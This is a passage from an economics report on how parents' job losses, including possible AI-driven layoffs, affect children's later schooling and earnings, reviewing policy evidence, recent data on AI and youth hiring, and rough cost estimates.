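No known study has followed the children of people who took part in Trade Adjustment Assistance, but a rough calculation suggests how much they could have gained. An extra $50,000 over ten years is $5,000 a year, and these workers had earned about $27,000 a year before their layoffs. If that was half of the family's income, retraining raised family income by about 9 percent. Among the American families that Page and colleagues studied, 9 percent more family income was associated with about 3 percent higher adult earnings for the children. The same method estimates that an American plant closure lowers children's adult earnings by 7 or 8 percent, so retraining might offset less than half of the harm. Even that is probably too optimistic, because better-off parents also help their children in ways that don't depend on money.

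The child's age would also matter. If a parent starts training when a daughter is 6, most of the extra income comes while she is still at school. If she is 16, most of it comes too late to help her finish school or pay for the start of college.

Retraining also led families to move. In counties with high unemployment, approved workers were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market. Their children may have gained from living near better jobs, but many probably had to change schools.

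Wage insurance offers faster help to a parent who finds work at lower pay. From 2009, part of the trade program paid workers over 50 some of the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000. Leibenluft describes a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive that compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent over the first two years and added $18,000 to earnings over four. Wage insurance also brought the government more revenue than it cost. This is strong evidence that it helps older workers, but few of them have small children, and nobody appears to have measured the effect on their children.

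### Who gets retrained, and for what

The trade program's greatest weakness was that it missed most of the people it was meant to help. As many as 2 million Americans lost jobs to Chinese competition in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Officials approved no applications in its first six years. Leibenluft argues that people displaced by AI should mostly be helped through programs open to all displaced workers, whatever the cause. Otherwise officials would again have to establish why each job disappeared before a family could get help.

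Retraining outside the trade program also seems to raise pay. Leung and Pei (2023), in *Further Education During Unemployment*, found that unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college earned 6 percent more three to four years later, after two years of lower earnings. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied training under the main federal program for job seekers. Before 2020, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,000 more a quarter than similar people who received only job-search help. By 2022–2024 the gain had risen to $3,000, mainly because trainees moved into occupations less exposed to AI.

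*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion from more than 23 million records of the same program. Participants rarely moved into work that was less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Their wages rose, but possibly only because people join such programs when their pay is unusually low. The other study estimated the benefit of occupational training against a comparison group and measured exposure to AI, while this one looked at participants in general and measured how routine their work was. Training may therefore help the people who get it even though the program as a whole changes few careers. Neither result is about the trainees' children.

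### Student aid and school funding

Student aid can reach a child whether or not the parent recovers from losing a job. Smith cites Castleman and Long's finding that about $2,000 more in need-based aid raised enrollment at public four-year universities in Florida by 3.2 percentage points.

The amount of aid needed to offset a parent's layoff depends on which estimate of the harm is right. Hilger found that an American father's layoff lowered college enrollment by about half a percentage point, which about $300 in additional aid per student would offset at the Florida rate. Pan and Ost found a drop of 10 percentage points, which would take more than $6,000 per student. These figures assume that each extra dollar has the same effect and that displaced families respond like the Florida students. They suggest that a typical amount of aid could fully offset the smaller drop but not the larger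 one.

Better early schooling can also raise college enrollment. In a Tennessee experiment that Smith cites, pupils in classes of about 15 instead of 22 from kindergarten to third grade were 1.8 percentage points more likely to go to college. That is over three times the drop in enrollment that Hilger measured. But small classes require spending on every pupil, including the many whose parents keep their jobs.

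School budgets can shrink when an area loses its main employer. Texas's "Robin Hood" system of sharing property taxes between districts prevented this after the China shock, but schools elsewhere spent 84 cents less for each dollar of property tax revenue they lost.

Bingley and colleagues used a benchmark in which marks fall by 0.04 SD when schools spend $1,300 less per pupil over four years. If a district lost $1,000 per pupil in property tax revenue each year, its schools would spend $840 less per pupil, and by that benchmark marks would fall by about 0.03 SD over four years. Although this drop is small for one pupil, it would affect every child in the district. Protecting school budgets would prevent this harm but would not reduce the losses inside families.

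### Preschool

The Danish findings support helping very young children, since those under 2 when a closure happened lost the most. Head Start, the American preschool program for poor families, mainly takes children aged 3 and 4, so it would reach these children only after the first shock, when many of their families might still be short of money.

Bailey, Sun and Timpe (2021), in *Prep School for Poor Kids*, compared Americans who were young enough to attend Head Start when it opened in their county with others who were slightly too old. Children who attended completed about 0.65 more years of schooling. That is a large gain, though smaller than the extra year of education that the Cherokee casino payments produced among the poorest children.

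A later randomized trial, the Head Start Impact Study, found much smaller benefits. Children who won a place in 2002 made early gains in language and other skills, but most of their advantage over the comparison group had disappeared by third grade. This may be partly because many children in the comparison group attended other preschools, which was less common in the 1960s. The earlier result might also reflect benefits that third-grade test scores do not capture. Head Start probably helps most where poor families have few other options.

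Childcare is less clearly helpful for an infant whose mother has just lost her job. Bingley and colleagues conclude that mothers' extra time with their children made up for part of the lost income. A nursery place could reduce that time, though it would also make it easier for the mother to look for work. No known study has tested whether preschool reduces the harm from a parent's displacement.

### Bringing factories to the children's region

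During the Second World War, the American government built large factories in places that private companies would not have chosen. Military planners wanted to spread production beyond the industrial cities, but companies wouldn't pay for huge plants that might be worthless after the war, so the government paid for them. It often picked a site because suitable land happened to be available. Ford built its bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan, for example, on land where Henry Ford had set up a charitable farm camp. Most of the wartime plants stayed open after 1945, many under private owners.

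*The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) used these decisions as a natural experiment. It compared 90 counties that received plants costing at least $10 million with 1,400 counties that did not, adjusting for population and leaving out the biggest manufacturing centers. The two groups had similar incomes before the war, and boys who grew up in them around 1910 had similar chances of moving up. By 1970, the counties with plants had 30 percent more manufacturing jobs, and typical family incomes were 7 to 8 percent higher.

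Men born in these counties in the 18 years before the war earned about $1,200 (2.5 percent) more a year as adults, in 2020 dollars. This average includes men who moved away and men who never worked in a factory. Sons of the lowest-paid parents gained 3 to 4 percent, while sons of the highest-paid gained nothing. Black men gained 4 to 6 percent and white men 2 to 3 percent. Women's own earnings did not rise, probably because factories stopped hiring most women after the war.

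Here, a 7 to 8 percent rise in local family income went with a 2.5 percent gain in children's adult earnings. That is in line with Stuart's study, in which children lost 3 to 5 percent of their adult earnings for each 10 percent fall in a county's earnings.

Stuart's results pointed to damage done in childhood, but the wartime plants seem to have helped mainly through the jobs available when the boys grew up. The youngest boys gained no more than the others, even though they spent more of their childhood near a plant and should have gained most if a better childhood had been the main cause. Sons of the poorest parents got about a quarter of a year more schooling, but education explains less than half of the overall rise in earnings.

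Where the men lived as adults mattered much more. Men born in plant counties who stayed there earned more than men who stayed in comparison counties, but those who left earned no more than men who left comparison counties. This pattern could be misleading if the ablest men were more likely to stay because of the plants, but Garin and Rothbaum found no sign of this in the men's schooling. Men from the plant counties were also more likely to work in high-paying industries.

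From 1944 to 1952, Finland had to send the Soviet Union industrial goods worth about 4 percent of its yearly output as war reparations. The state paid for a rapid expansion of industries such as shipbuilding and machinery. In *War Reparations, Structural Change, and Intergenerational Mobility*, Mitrunen (2024) found that children and young adults in the municipalities most involved later had higher incomes and more education than similar people elsewhere. Children of parents without primary education were also more likely to reach executive jobs. Schooling seems to have mattered more than in the United States, since new technical colleges and vocational schools opened in these areas. The benefits came mainly from advanced heavy industry, which had to train workers and modernize, rather than from older industries that could fill the orders with existing equipment.

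### Would a new plant do as much today?

Large American factories that opened in the 1980s and 1990s brought jobs, but Garin and Rothbaum re-examined them and found that average manufacturing wages in those counties did not rise. The wartime plants, by contrast, had faced little foreign competition, had strong unions and needed many workers without much education. Garin (2025), in *Do Place-Based Industrial Interventions Help "Left-Behind" Workers?*, argues that local investment helps disadvantaged workers most when it lets them learn new skills and move up, and that the wartime case may be an exception.

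The size of the investment may matter too, since wartime plants costing $1 million to $10 million had no detectable effect on children's later earnings. Attracting a factory to one county can also hurt another if the company would otherwise have built it there.

Neither country's program responded to mass layoffs. The American counties had not recently lost an industry, so the study shows what happens when good jobs arrive, but not whether new jobs can repair the damage after old ones disappear. The United States has done little to test this. After the North American Free Trade Agreement, it set up a fund for counties that had lost jobs to Mexico and Canada, but the fund received less than $45 million and took over three years to start paying out.

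### Moving the family instead

Children who move to a better neighborhood benefit more if they move young. Moving to Opportunity, a trial that began in the 1990s, held a lottery among poor families in public housing in five American cities. Some winners received vouchers usable only in low-poverty neighborhoods. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, followed the children into adulthood. For those under 13 at the time of the lottery, moving with such a voucher raised earnings in their mid-twenties by about 31 percent. Older children did not gain and may have lost slightly, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives and left them few years to benefit from the new neighborhood.

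These results are compatible with those from the wartime plants. A better neighborhood can change a child's school, friends and safety, and those advantages grow with each year there and last after the child leaves. A new factory mainly changes the jobs available locally, which can help someone who was already 18 when it opened but does little for people who move away. If both findings apply to displaced families, a family with a small child might gain most from moving to a better neighborhood, while a teenager might gain more from good jobs nearby.

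The trial's results may well not apply to the families of displaced workers. The families in the trial were very poor, and most moved within the same metropolitan area. A displaced steelworker who leaves a declining town for a distant city may give up a house, relatives who help with childcare and a school that the children like. The 31 percent gain is also measured from low earnings of about $11,000 a year, so it is not directly comparable with the 9 percent loss among Canadian sons of displaced fathers.

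### Which policies have been tested on displaced families?

Besides the Brazilian study of unemployment insurance, the most direct test comes from Israel. Aloni and Avivi (2024), in *Cash Transfers and Intergenerational Insurance*, studied mass layoffs between 1999 and 2009, when the government sharply cut the monthly benefit paid to all families with children. In families with below-median income, a parent's job loss lowered the share of children who earned the certificate needed for university by 3.7 percentage points. Richer families showed no such effect.

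The cuts were deepest for large families, so Aloni and Avivi could test whether job loss did more harm where families had lost more in benefits. Among low-income families, each 1,000 shekels (about $300) of lost benefits reduced the share of children with a certificate by a further 0.5 percentage points. The average cut could account for about half of the harm from job loss. The cuts also pushed some low-income parents back into work sooner, which reduced the short-run fall in their earnings by about a tenth. Their children still did worse, which suggests that the steady benefit had helped them more than a parent's quicker return to work did.

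Aloni and Avivi could only project how this would affect the children's earnings at 30. No policy has yet met all three criteria in the table, which are that researchers studied displaced families, followed the children and found better outcomes in adulthood.

| Policy | Tested on displaced families? | Children followed? | Better adult outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance (Brazil, Britto and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, for about three years | Not yet known |
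| Child benefits (Israel, Aloni and Avivi) | Yes | Yes, to the end of high school | Projected only |
| Food stamps, tax credits and mothers' pensions (United States) | Not separately | Yes | Yes, though the tax credit's role is disputed |
| Monthly cash from birth (United States) | No, poor mothers | Yes, results to age 4 | Too early to know |
| Public health insurance for children (United States) | Not separately | Yes, to age 28 | Yes |
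| Retraining under Trade Adjustment Assistance | Yes | No known study | Unknown; parents earned more for several years |
| Wage insurance for workers over 50 | Yes | No known study | Unknown; parents earned more over four years |
| Student aid (Florida) | No | Yes, into college | More enrollment |
| Protected school budgets (Texas) | Hard-hit counties, not individual families | Yes, to age 30 | Earnings recovered, but the role of funding is untested |
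| Head Start | No | Yes | Yes for early cohorts |
| Large wartime plants (United States) | No | Yes | Yes for men, by 2.5 percent |
| Moving to Opportunity | No | Yes, to their mid-twenties | Yes if under 13 at the lottery |

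## What data from 2025 and 2026 show about AI, parents and young workers

Few parents seem to have needed any of these policies because of AI so far. Payroll and survey data from the United States, France and Canada show no wave of AI layoffs through mid-2026. They do show that employers are hiring young people more slowly, and in the United States and France the slowdown is sharpest in the occupations most exposed to AI. For now, the next generation is more likely to feel AI's effects when looking for a first job than through a parent's layoff.

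### Young and older workers in the United States

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records that ADP processes for other firms. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

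Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. From 2022 to 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent.

The 19 percent gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young people already in those occupations became less likely to leave their employers, so the figure doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs.

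AI is a plausible cause. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, but not where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

But employment in more and less exposed occupations had already followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Education complicates the comparison more. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points once the researchers allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, the estimate was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Graduate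 jobs may be in a general slump, or AI may affect young people mainly through graduate jobs. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

Most parents of school-age children are older than 25, and the figures for older workers are reassuring. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10 percent. In less exposed occupations, growth ranged from 5 to 16 percent, depending on age group.

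A stable total can still hide some layoffs, because a parent who loses one job and soon finds a similar one doesn't change it. The main sample also includes only firms that stayed in the records throughout, so it misses the closures that much of the research about children relies on. The researchers report that their main patterns hold when they let firms enter and leave the sample. They also cite a 2026 study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in exposed occupations. If later data confirm this, some children have already been affected.

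### Missing white-collar jobs

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American organizations that study work and skills, likewise points to weak hiring. Its main finding, as described by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. This is the gap between the actual total of about 31.9 million and the 33.4 million there would have been if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace, not a count of people who lost work.

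White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employment can fall without layoffs. If ten of an office's 100 clerks retire or resign in a year and the employer replaces only five, the office ends the year with 95 clerks.

The size of the gap depends on whether the old trend would have continued. The report's researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. A second finding relates more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the broader economy had hardly changed.

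### Mixed results from France and Canada

The French data resemble the American ones. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, combined administrative records of hires and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that people aged 21 to 29 were getting about 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year in the most exposed occupations than before ChatGPT. But young people in these occupations also left their jobs less often. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms, so these results don't show that AI has reduced the number of jobs.

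In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in the jobs least exposed to AI. A Statistics Canada study found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or caused more people to leave their jobs, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). An earlier study by the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI.

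| Country and measure | Most exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| France: new permanent contracts, ages 21–29 | −28% | −7.5% |
| France: permanent contracts ended, ages 21–29 | −23% | −6% |
| Canada: hiring rate, ages 15–29 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

The American figures compare the top two fifths of occupations with the bottom three fifths. The Canadian "most exposed" group contains jobs in which AI could replace workers more easily than assist them.

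The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. The Canadian figures include temporary jobs and teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants. A slump in such work would lower hiring in the group least exposed to AI. Canada also faced American tariffs and large swings in immigration during these years, and the study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi said it was hard to separate the effects of AI from everything else.

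Hiring in Canadian jobs that involve a lot of coding did drop, from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. But it had exceeded 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may simply have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. American software companies may have done the same, but that wouldn't explain why the American gap remains when they are excluded.

The French Treasury (DG Trésor) finds that the first layoffs attributable to AI are mainly in finance and information technology, but considers it too early to determine AI's total effect on employment. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that the employment adjustment in computer programming seems to have fallen mostly on young entrants in both France and the United States.

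### What weak hiring means for children

Studies of displacement look at parents who lost a steady job. A 23-year-old who can't get hired usually has no children yet, so no child loses a parent's wage. The person harmed is someone's grown child, whose parents may both still have their jobs.

Weak hiring could still affect whether and when people have children. In Norway, childless couples were less likely to have a first child after the woman lost her job. Young people who can't find a first job might also postpone having a family. The Norwegians who lost jobs in their twenties had almost fully recovered their earnings within four years, but they had already started their careers, and weak hiring makes it difficult to start one.

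A layoff also hurts parents more when few firms are hiring, as happened in earlier American recessions. If employers keep their current staff but hire few others, children whose parents have jobs may be fairly safe, while the few whose parents lose their jobs could suffer more than usual.

Weak hiring may hurt some parents who never lose a job, and studies of layoffs don't count their families. In testimony to the US Senate, Heck described secretarial, bookkeeping and customer service positions as "Gateway jobs", which people in low-wage work use to reach better-paid careers. Half of the ten largest occupations with high AI exposure are gateway jobs. If a shop assistant can no longer move into bookkeeping, her children will grow up with less money than they would have had.

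### Which parents have exposed jobs?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues group workers by age, which is a poor guide to who has children at home, so their data can't show how many children have a parent in an exposed occupation. French figures by sex suggest that mothers' jobs are more at risk than fathers'. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that women hold about 2.8 million of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs in France, or nearly 63 percent, although they make up 49.5 percent of all employees. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed. Women in the United States are also more exposed than men on average.

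Robots, by contrast, mostly replaced factory work that men did. The evidence on mothers' job losses is too mixed to predict that AI layoffs will cost families less money and harm children less than layoffs caused by robots did, even though mothers usually earn less than fathers.

Exposed parents probably have more education on average than the factory workers in earlier studies, because exposed jobs more often require a college degree. But the most exposed French occupations range from word-processing operators to journalists and financial analysts, whose families differ greatly in income. Earlier studies disagree about which children suffer most. A laid-off financial analyst with teenage children resembles the better-educated Norwegian parents whose children's marks fell furthest, while a typist with a baby and no savings is more like the poorer Danish parents, whose infants were the worst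 affected. Payroll records don't include savings, so they can't show how many exposed families are like the typist's.

The jobs AI replaces may also be less concentrated in particular places than factory jobs were. A textile mill could employ much of a town, but nearly every town has secretaries and bookkeepers. If AI mainly replaced office staff, fewer children would live in towns that had lost their main employer, though more places would lose some jobs. Finance and software firms are more concentrated, often in large cities with many other employers. A laid-off parent there may have more alternatives than a displaced millworker did, unless those employers also need fewer people. These are inferences from where such work is usually done, not from observed AI layoffs.

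The Goldman Sachs analysis of earlier technologies suggests that a displaced parent recovers more slowly when a whole occupation is declining. But some of the workers it studied may have had less education than the office workers now exposed to AI, which could have made it harder for them to change careers. The analysis tracked the workers' earnings but did not follow their children.

### What students might be responding to

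Hiring of young people is now weakest in occupations that often require a degree. In Texas, by contrast, Chinese competition destroyed factory jobs but left most graduate jobs intact, so going to college was a sensible response. Some students may now choose a different subject or study for longer, and others may skip college to learn a trade. Hiring data don't show whether students are changing their plans because of AI.

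A student in a field exposed to AI could reasonably decide for or against getting a degree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that graduates in suitable jobs earn $15,000 a year more than people who started work after high school, and that other graduates earn no more than those people. If one graduate in five can't find a suitable job, the average gain from a degree falls to $12,000 a year. But if weak hiring also makes it harder for school leavers to find work, students give up less income by studying.

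Steering students away from every exposed occupation would also be a mistake, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment where people mainly use AI to help them work. They found the same kind of gap among young people in jobs that don't require a degree, so skipping college doesn't guarantee protection.

Surveys could ask students whether AI has affected their choices, but some would probably name AI because it is in the news. Enrollment records would be more convincing if they showed that students began leaving the subjects that lead to AI-exposed occupations only after late 2022.

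If students abandon exposed subjects, employers will have fewer young graduates to hire, which could be mistaken for AI reducing demand for workers. This shift in subjects probably explains little of the American gap so far. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were between 18 and 22 when ChatGPT came out, so many of the graduates among them had already chosen a subject. A shortage of applicants should also have pushed up pay, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment came through employment rather than base pay.

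### How researchers could measure the effects on children

No known study has measured how children fare after a parent loses a job to AI. Such a study would need data on which parents lost jobs, whether AI was the reason and what happened to their children. Denmark and Norway already link data on parents' jobs to their children's school marks. Establishing the reason is harder, because an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or fail to mention AI when AI was the cause.

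The French approach of matching employment records with a survey of firms' AI use could help if researchers added children's school records. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) describes the data that the US government collects as workplaces adopt AI.

A good study design would compare parents in exposed and less exposed occupations at the same firm, before and after it adopts AI, and then check whether the same gap appears at similar firms that adopt it later. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would not be enough, because successful firms may adopt AI sooner and struggling ones may use it to cut costs.

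Such a study would need many families. The Danish closures lowered infants' later mathematics marks by 0.04 SD. By a standard calculation, a simple comparison with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small would need about 10,000 children of displaced parents and the same number of other children. An effect of 0.10 SD, like the one among Norwegian teenagers, would require only about 1,600 in each group. If AI layoffs remain rare, it may take years for even a whole country's records to contain enough cases.

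Young people who never got a first job have no layoff date from which to measure effects. Researchers could instead take graduates in the same subject who entered the job market before and after late 2022, and compare how much they earn and when they have children. They could use graduates in subjects less exposed to AI to account for the general state of the economy.

Surveys can detect changes in children's mental health within a year or two of a parent's job loss. For children who were 12 when AI displaced a parent in 2025, marks from the end of compulsory school should be available around 2029, but their adult earnings will take much longer to observe.

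## What the past estimates imply for advanced AI

Estimates from earlier layoffs can give a rough figure for how much AI might harm the children of displaced parents. They work fairly well if AI adds a modest number of layoffs to an otherwise healthy economy, but they are unreliable for advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most paid work at a cost that competes with human wages.

### A million more displaced parents

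If AI caused one million more American parents to lose their jobs in a single year, the layoffs would affect 2 million children, assuming that each parent has two children and that no two of these parents live together.

Hilger (2013) provides a low estimate in *Do Tax Credits for Parents Affect Child College Enrollment?* He predicted that a father's layoff would cost each child $1,000 to $3,000 in lifetime earnings, based on the small drop in college attendance and what he calls strong assumptions. For 2 million children, the loss would total $2 billion to $6 billion.

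Uguccioni found a much larger loss, about $2,500 a year, among Canadians who were 2 to 10 when a parent became unemployed. To turn this into a lifetime figure, assume that every child was 6 at the time and loses $2,500 in each year from age 25 to 64. The first loss comes 19 years after the layoff and the last one 58 years after it. Economists give less weight to losses that are further away, and at a discount rate of 3 percent a year the total is worth

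2,500 × (1/1.03¹⁹ + 1/1.03²⁰ + … + 1/1.03⁵⁸) ≈ $34,000 per child

or $68 billion for all 2 million. Changing the assumptions gives other totals:

| Assumptions | Loss per child | Loss for 2 million children |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate (Hilger) | $1,000–$3,000 | $2–6 billion |
| High estimate (Uguccioni), 3% discount rate | $34,000 | $68 billion |
| High estimate, 5% discount rate | $18,000 | $36 billion |
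| High estimate, but the loss ends at age 34 | $12,500 | $25 billion |
| High estimate for ages 2–10, middle of the low range for the rest | $34,000 or $2,000 | $36 billion |

The estimated loss per child depends most on the choice of study. The high estimate is about 17 times the middle of Hilger's range. Raising the discount rate to 5 percent only halves the high estimate. Assuming the loss ends at 34, the oldest age at which Uguccioni measured earnings, cuts the high estimate by a little over 60 percent but still leaves it several times larger than Hilger's.

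But the two estimates mostly describe children of different ages. Hilger studied layoffs that happened when children were 12 or older, and Uguccioni also found smaller losses after age 10 and none in the late teens. If the 2 million children are spread evenly from birth to 17, half are between 2 and 10. Applying each estimate to roughly the ages it covers gives the $36 billion in the last row, which is more plausible than either extreme.

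That figure could still be too high, because Uguccioni's matching may not have removed all the differences between families, and because the $2,500 is presumably in Canadian dollars, which are worth less than American ones. It could also be too low, because it assigns the smaller loss to infants, who suffered most in Denmark, and because Hilger's prediction counts only what children lose through college.

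### Why the total can't simply be multiplied

If AI displaced 20 million parents, multiplying the first two rows by 20 would give a loss of between $40 billion and $1.4 trillion. Neither figure would be very reliable, because comparisons of affected and unaffected families miss any effect that is the same for both groups.

Comparing the children of laid-off workers with children whose parents kept their jobs can understate the harm from layoffs, because both groups may be affected. Research by Ananat and colleagues, as reported by Inside Higher Ed, found that when 1 percent of a state's working-age population lost their jobs, eighth-grade math scores fell by more than the children of laid-off workers could account for. Some children whose parents kept their jobs lost about a third as much as those whose parents were laid off. A study that used these children for comparison would find only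 two-thirds of the loss among the children of laid-off workers and none of the loss among the others. If three children were indirectly affected for every one whose parent lost a job, the study would miss indirect harm as large as all the direct harm.

Earnings ranks have a different problem. They can't show whether a whole generation has become poorer, because the average rank of any age group is always 50.5. Suppose children of displaced parents always end up 4 ranks below other children. If 1 percent of parents lose their jobs, their children average about rank 46.5 and everyone else stays at about 50.5. If half of parents lose their jobs, the two groups average 48.5 and 52.5. If all parents lose their jobs, their children average 50.5, even though the whole generation may be poorer.

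Part of the measured loss may also be offset by other children's gains. A Norwegian pupil whose grades fall after a parent's layoff can miss a place at a good high school, but another pupil then gets that place, so the country loses less than the sum of the individual losses. Multiplying the average loss per child by the number of children affected could therefore overstate the national loss as well as understate it.

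Families also recover partly because the rest of the economy is still working. Hilger found that after an American father's layoff, lower taxes made up for about a fifth of his lost earnings. His wife earned about $600 a year more, and his teenage children became slightly more likely to have a job. Wives and teenagers can't find this extra work if employers everywhere need fewer people. A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages would also find it harder to cut taxes for displaced families, unless it taxed the profits from AI instead.

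### How AI layoffs could differ from earlier ones

Parents in jobs exposed to AI probably earn more on average and have more savings than the factory workers in earlier studies, which should reduce the harm to their children if they lose their jobs. In Denmark, savings seem to have protected infants.

Savings may do less to protect teenagers' college plans. In Hilger's data, a father's layoff had no significant effect on college attendance in families with incomes below $40,000, and all of the clear effects were in families with higher incomes. According to a survey he cites, parents with incomes below $35,000 covered 19 percent of college costs, while those with incomes above $100,000 covered 61 percent. Better-off students therefore have more parental support to lose. Among families with incomes above $40,000, those with more savings fared no better.

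Hilger also questions the Canadian closure study's finding that layoffs hurt poor children more. He saw the same pattern when he compared American families affected by closures with other families. When he removed selection by comparing them with families whose closures came later, the effects were small at every income level. He had too few closures, however, to compare the levels precisely. Higher pay is therefore a weaker reason for optimism than it first appears.

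Workers displaced in the past could look for work in another industry or region. If AI can do most jobs, retraining or moving may only postpone the next layoff. This would make the harm worse, and a child could be affected twice, first through a parent's job and later through their own.

Uguccioni reports that Canadians who were 6 or 7 when a parent became unemployed earned about 6 percent less in their early thirties. A study he cites suggests that being laid off themselves would reduce their after-tax income by about 10 percent over five years. If the two losses compound, someone who experiences both would have roughly 15 percent less income (0.94 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85).

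The combined loss could well be larger. The Minneapolis Fed's *The long coattails of economic inequality* reports that after a layoff, workers with less wealthy parents have lower earnings and more unemployment than similar workers with wealthier parents. Education explains about half the difference. Some of the rest may come from help that wealthier parents can give, such as paying the rent while a grown child looks for a suitable job. If AI displaced both generations, fewer parents could afford to help.

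Losing a job may carry less stigma when most of the neighbors lose theirs too, as with workplace closures, but the benefit could be modest. Ananat and colleagues found that young people's mental health worsened when many people in their state lost jobs. Among young African Americans, the share who reported suicidal thoughts rose by 2.33 percentage points.

**More time with parents.** After earlier layoffs, parents' extra time at home has at best offset part of the harm to children. Past layoffs provide no evidence on the effects of a general fall in working hours, which might be better for children than unemployment because parents would have more free time without having to search for work or fear losing the house.

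Unlike a factory closure in a recession, AI that does the same work more cheaply raises national output, and the gain could more than pay for the harm to children. In a $30 trillion economy, a 1 percent increase is worth $300 billion a year, more than four times the high estimate of what the children of a million displaced parents would lose over their whole lives. But the money goes first to the owners of AI and to customers through lower prices. Displaced families get enough to offset their losses only if governments or employers pass it on.

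If AI lowers the pay of graduates as well, staying in school longer would protect children less than it protected young Texans after the China shock.

A lower return to schooling would also distort any projection based on Hilger's study, because his estimate of lost lifetime earnings depends on how much more college graduates earn than other workers. If AI halved that difference, the estimated loss from a parent's layoff would fall to only $500 to $1,500 per child for the same drop in college attendance, even as graduates themselves became poorer.

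Nobody has measured most of these differences well enough to add them up. The potential gain from higher output is probably the largest, so the outcome for children depends heavily on who receives that gain.

### When machines leave the young with less to save

Economists use overlapping-generations models to study how such gains and losses pass from one generation to the next. In the simplest kind, people work when young, save part of their wages and live on those savings in retirement. The savings pay for the machines that the next generation works with. In such a model, automation can harm people who are not yet born. If it lowers young workers' wages, they save less and the next generation has less capital to work with, which lowers wages again.

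The invented example below shows how this could happen. Young workers always save half of their wages, and machines last for one generation. Automation raises output by 10 percent at first, but it also raises machine owners' share of income from 40 percent to about 55 percent.

| | Output | Young workers' wages | Saved for new machines | Retired owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
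| First generation | 110 | 50 | 25 | 60 |
| Second generation | 100 | 45 | 23 | 54 |
| Third generation | 94 | 43 | 21 | 51 |
| In the long run | 88 | 40 | 20 | 48 |

People already retired when automation arrives gain the most, because they own the machines. The first generation of workers has less to spend when young but more in retirement, and comes out ahead overall. In the long run, people spend 20 while working and 48 when old, compared with 30 and 40 before automation. Their lifetime total is slightly lower, and they spend a third less during the years when most people raise children.

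A transfer can prevent this. Suppose the government taxes a sixth of the retired owners' income, or 10 in the first generation, and gives it to young workers. The workers then have 60 again and save 30, so the next generation starts with as many machines as before automation and output stays at 110. The retired keep 50, 10 more than before automation. Every generation is at least as well off as it would have been without automation. The example assumes that people keep saving half of their income despite the tax. If they saved less, some of the gain would disappear.

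The harm in this example depends on automation lowering wages, but automation may raise them. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, built an overlapping-generations model in which AI replaces workers in some tasks but makes them more productive in others. Under his main assumptions, the productivity effect is stronger, so wages rise, people are better off, and families have slightly more children because they can afford them.

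This result reverses only if firms can substitute AI for workers much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates are limited reassurance about the future, because they come from technologies that could do only part of what workers do. AI that can do most paid work would be a much closer substitute. Yango's model is therefore better evidence about partial automation than about advanced AI.

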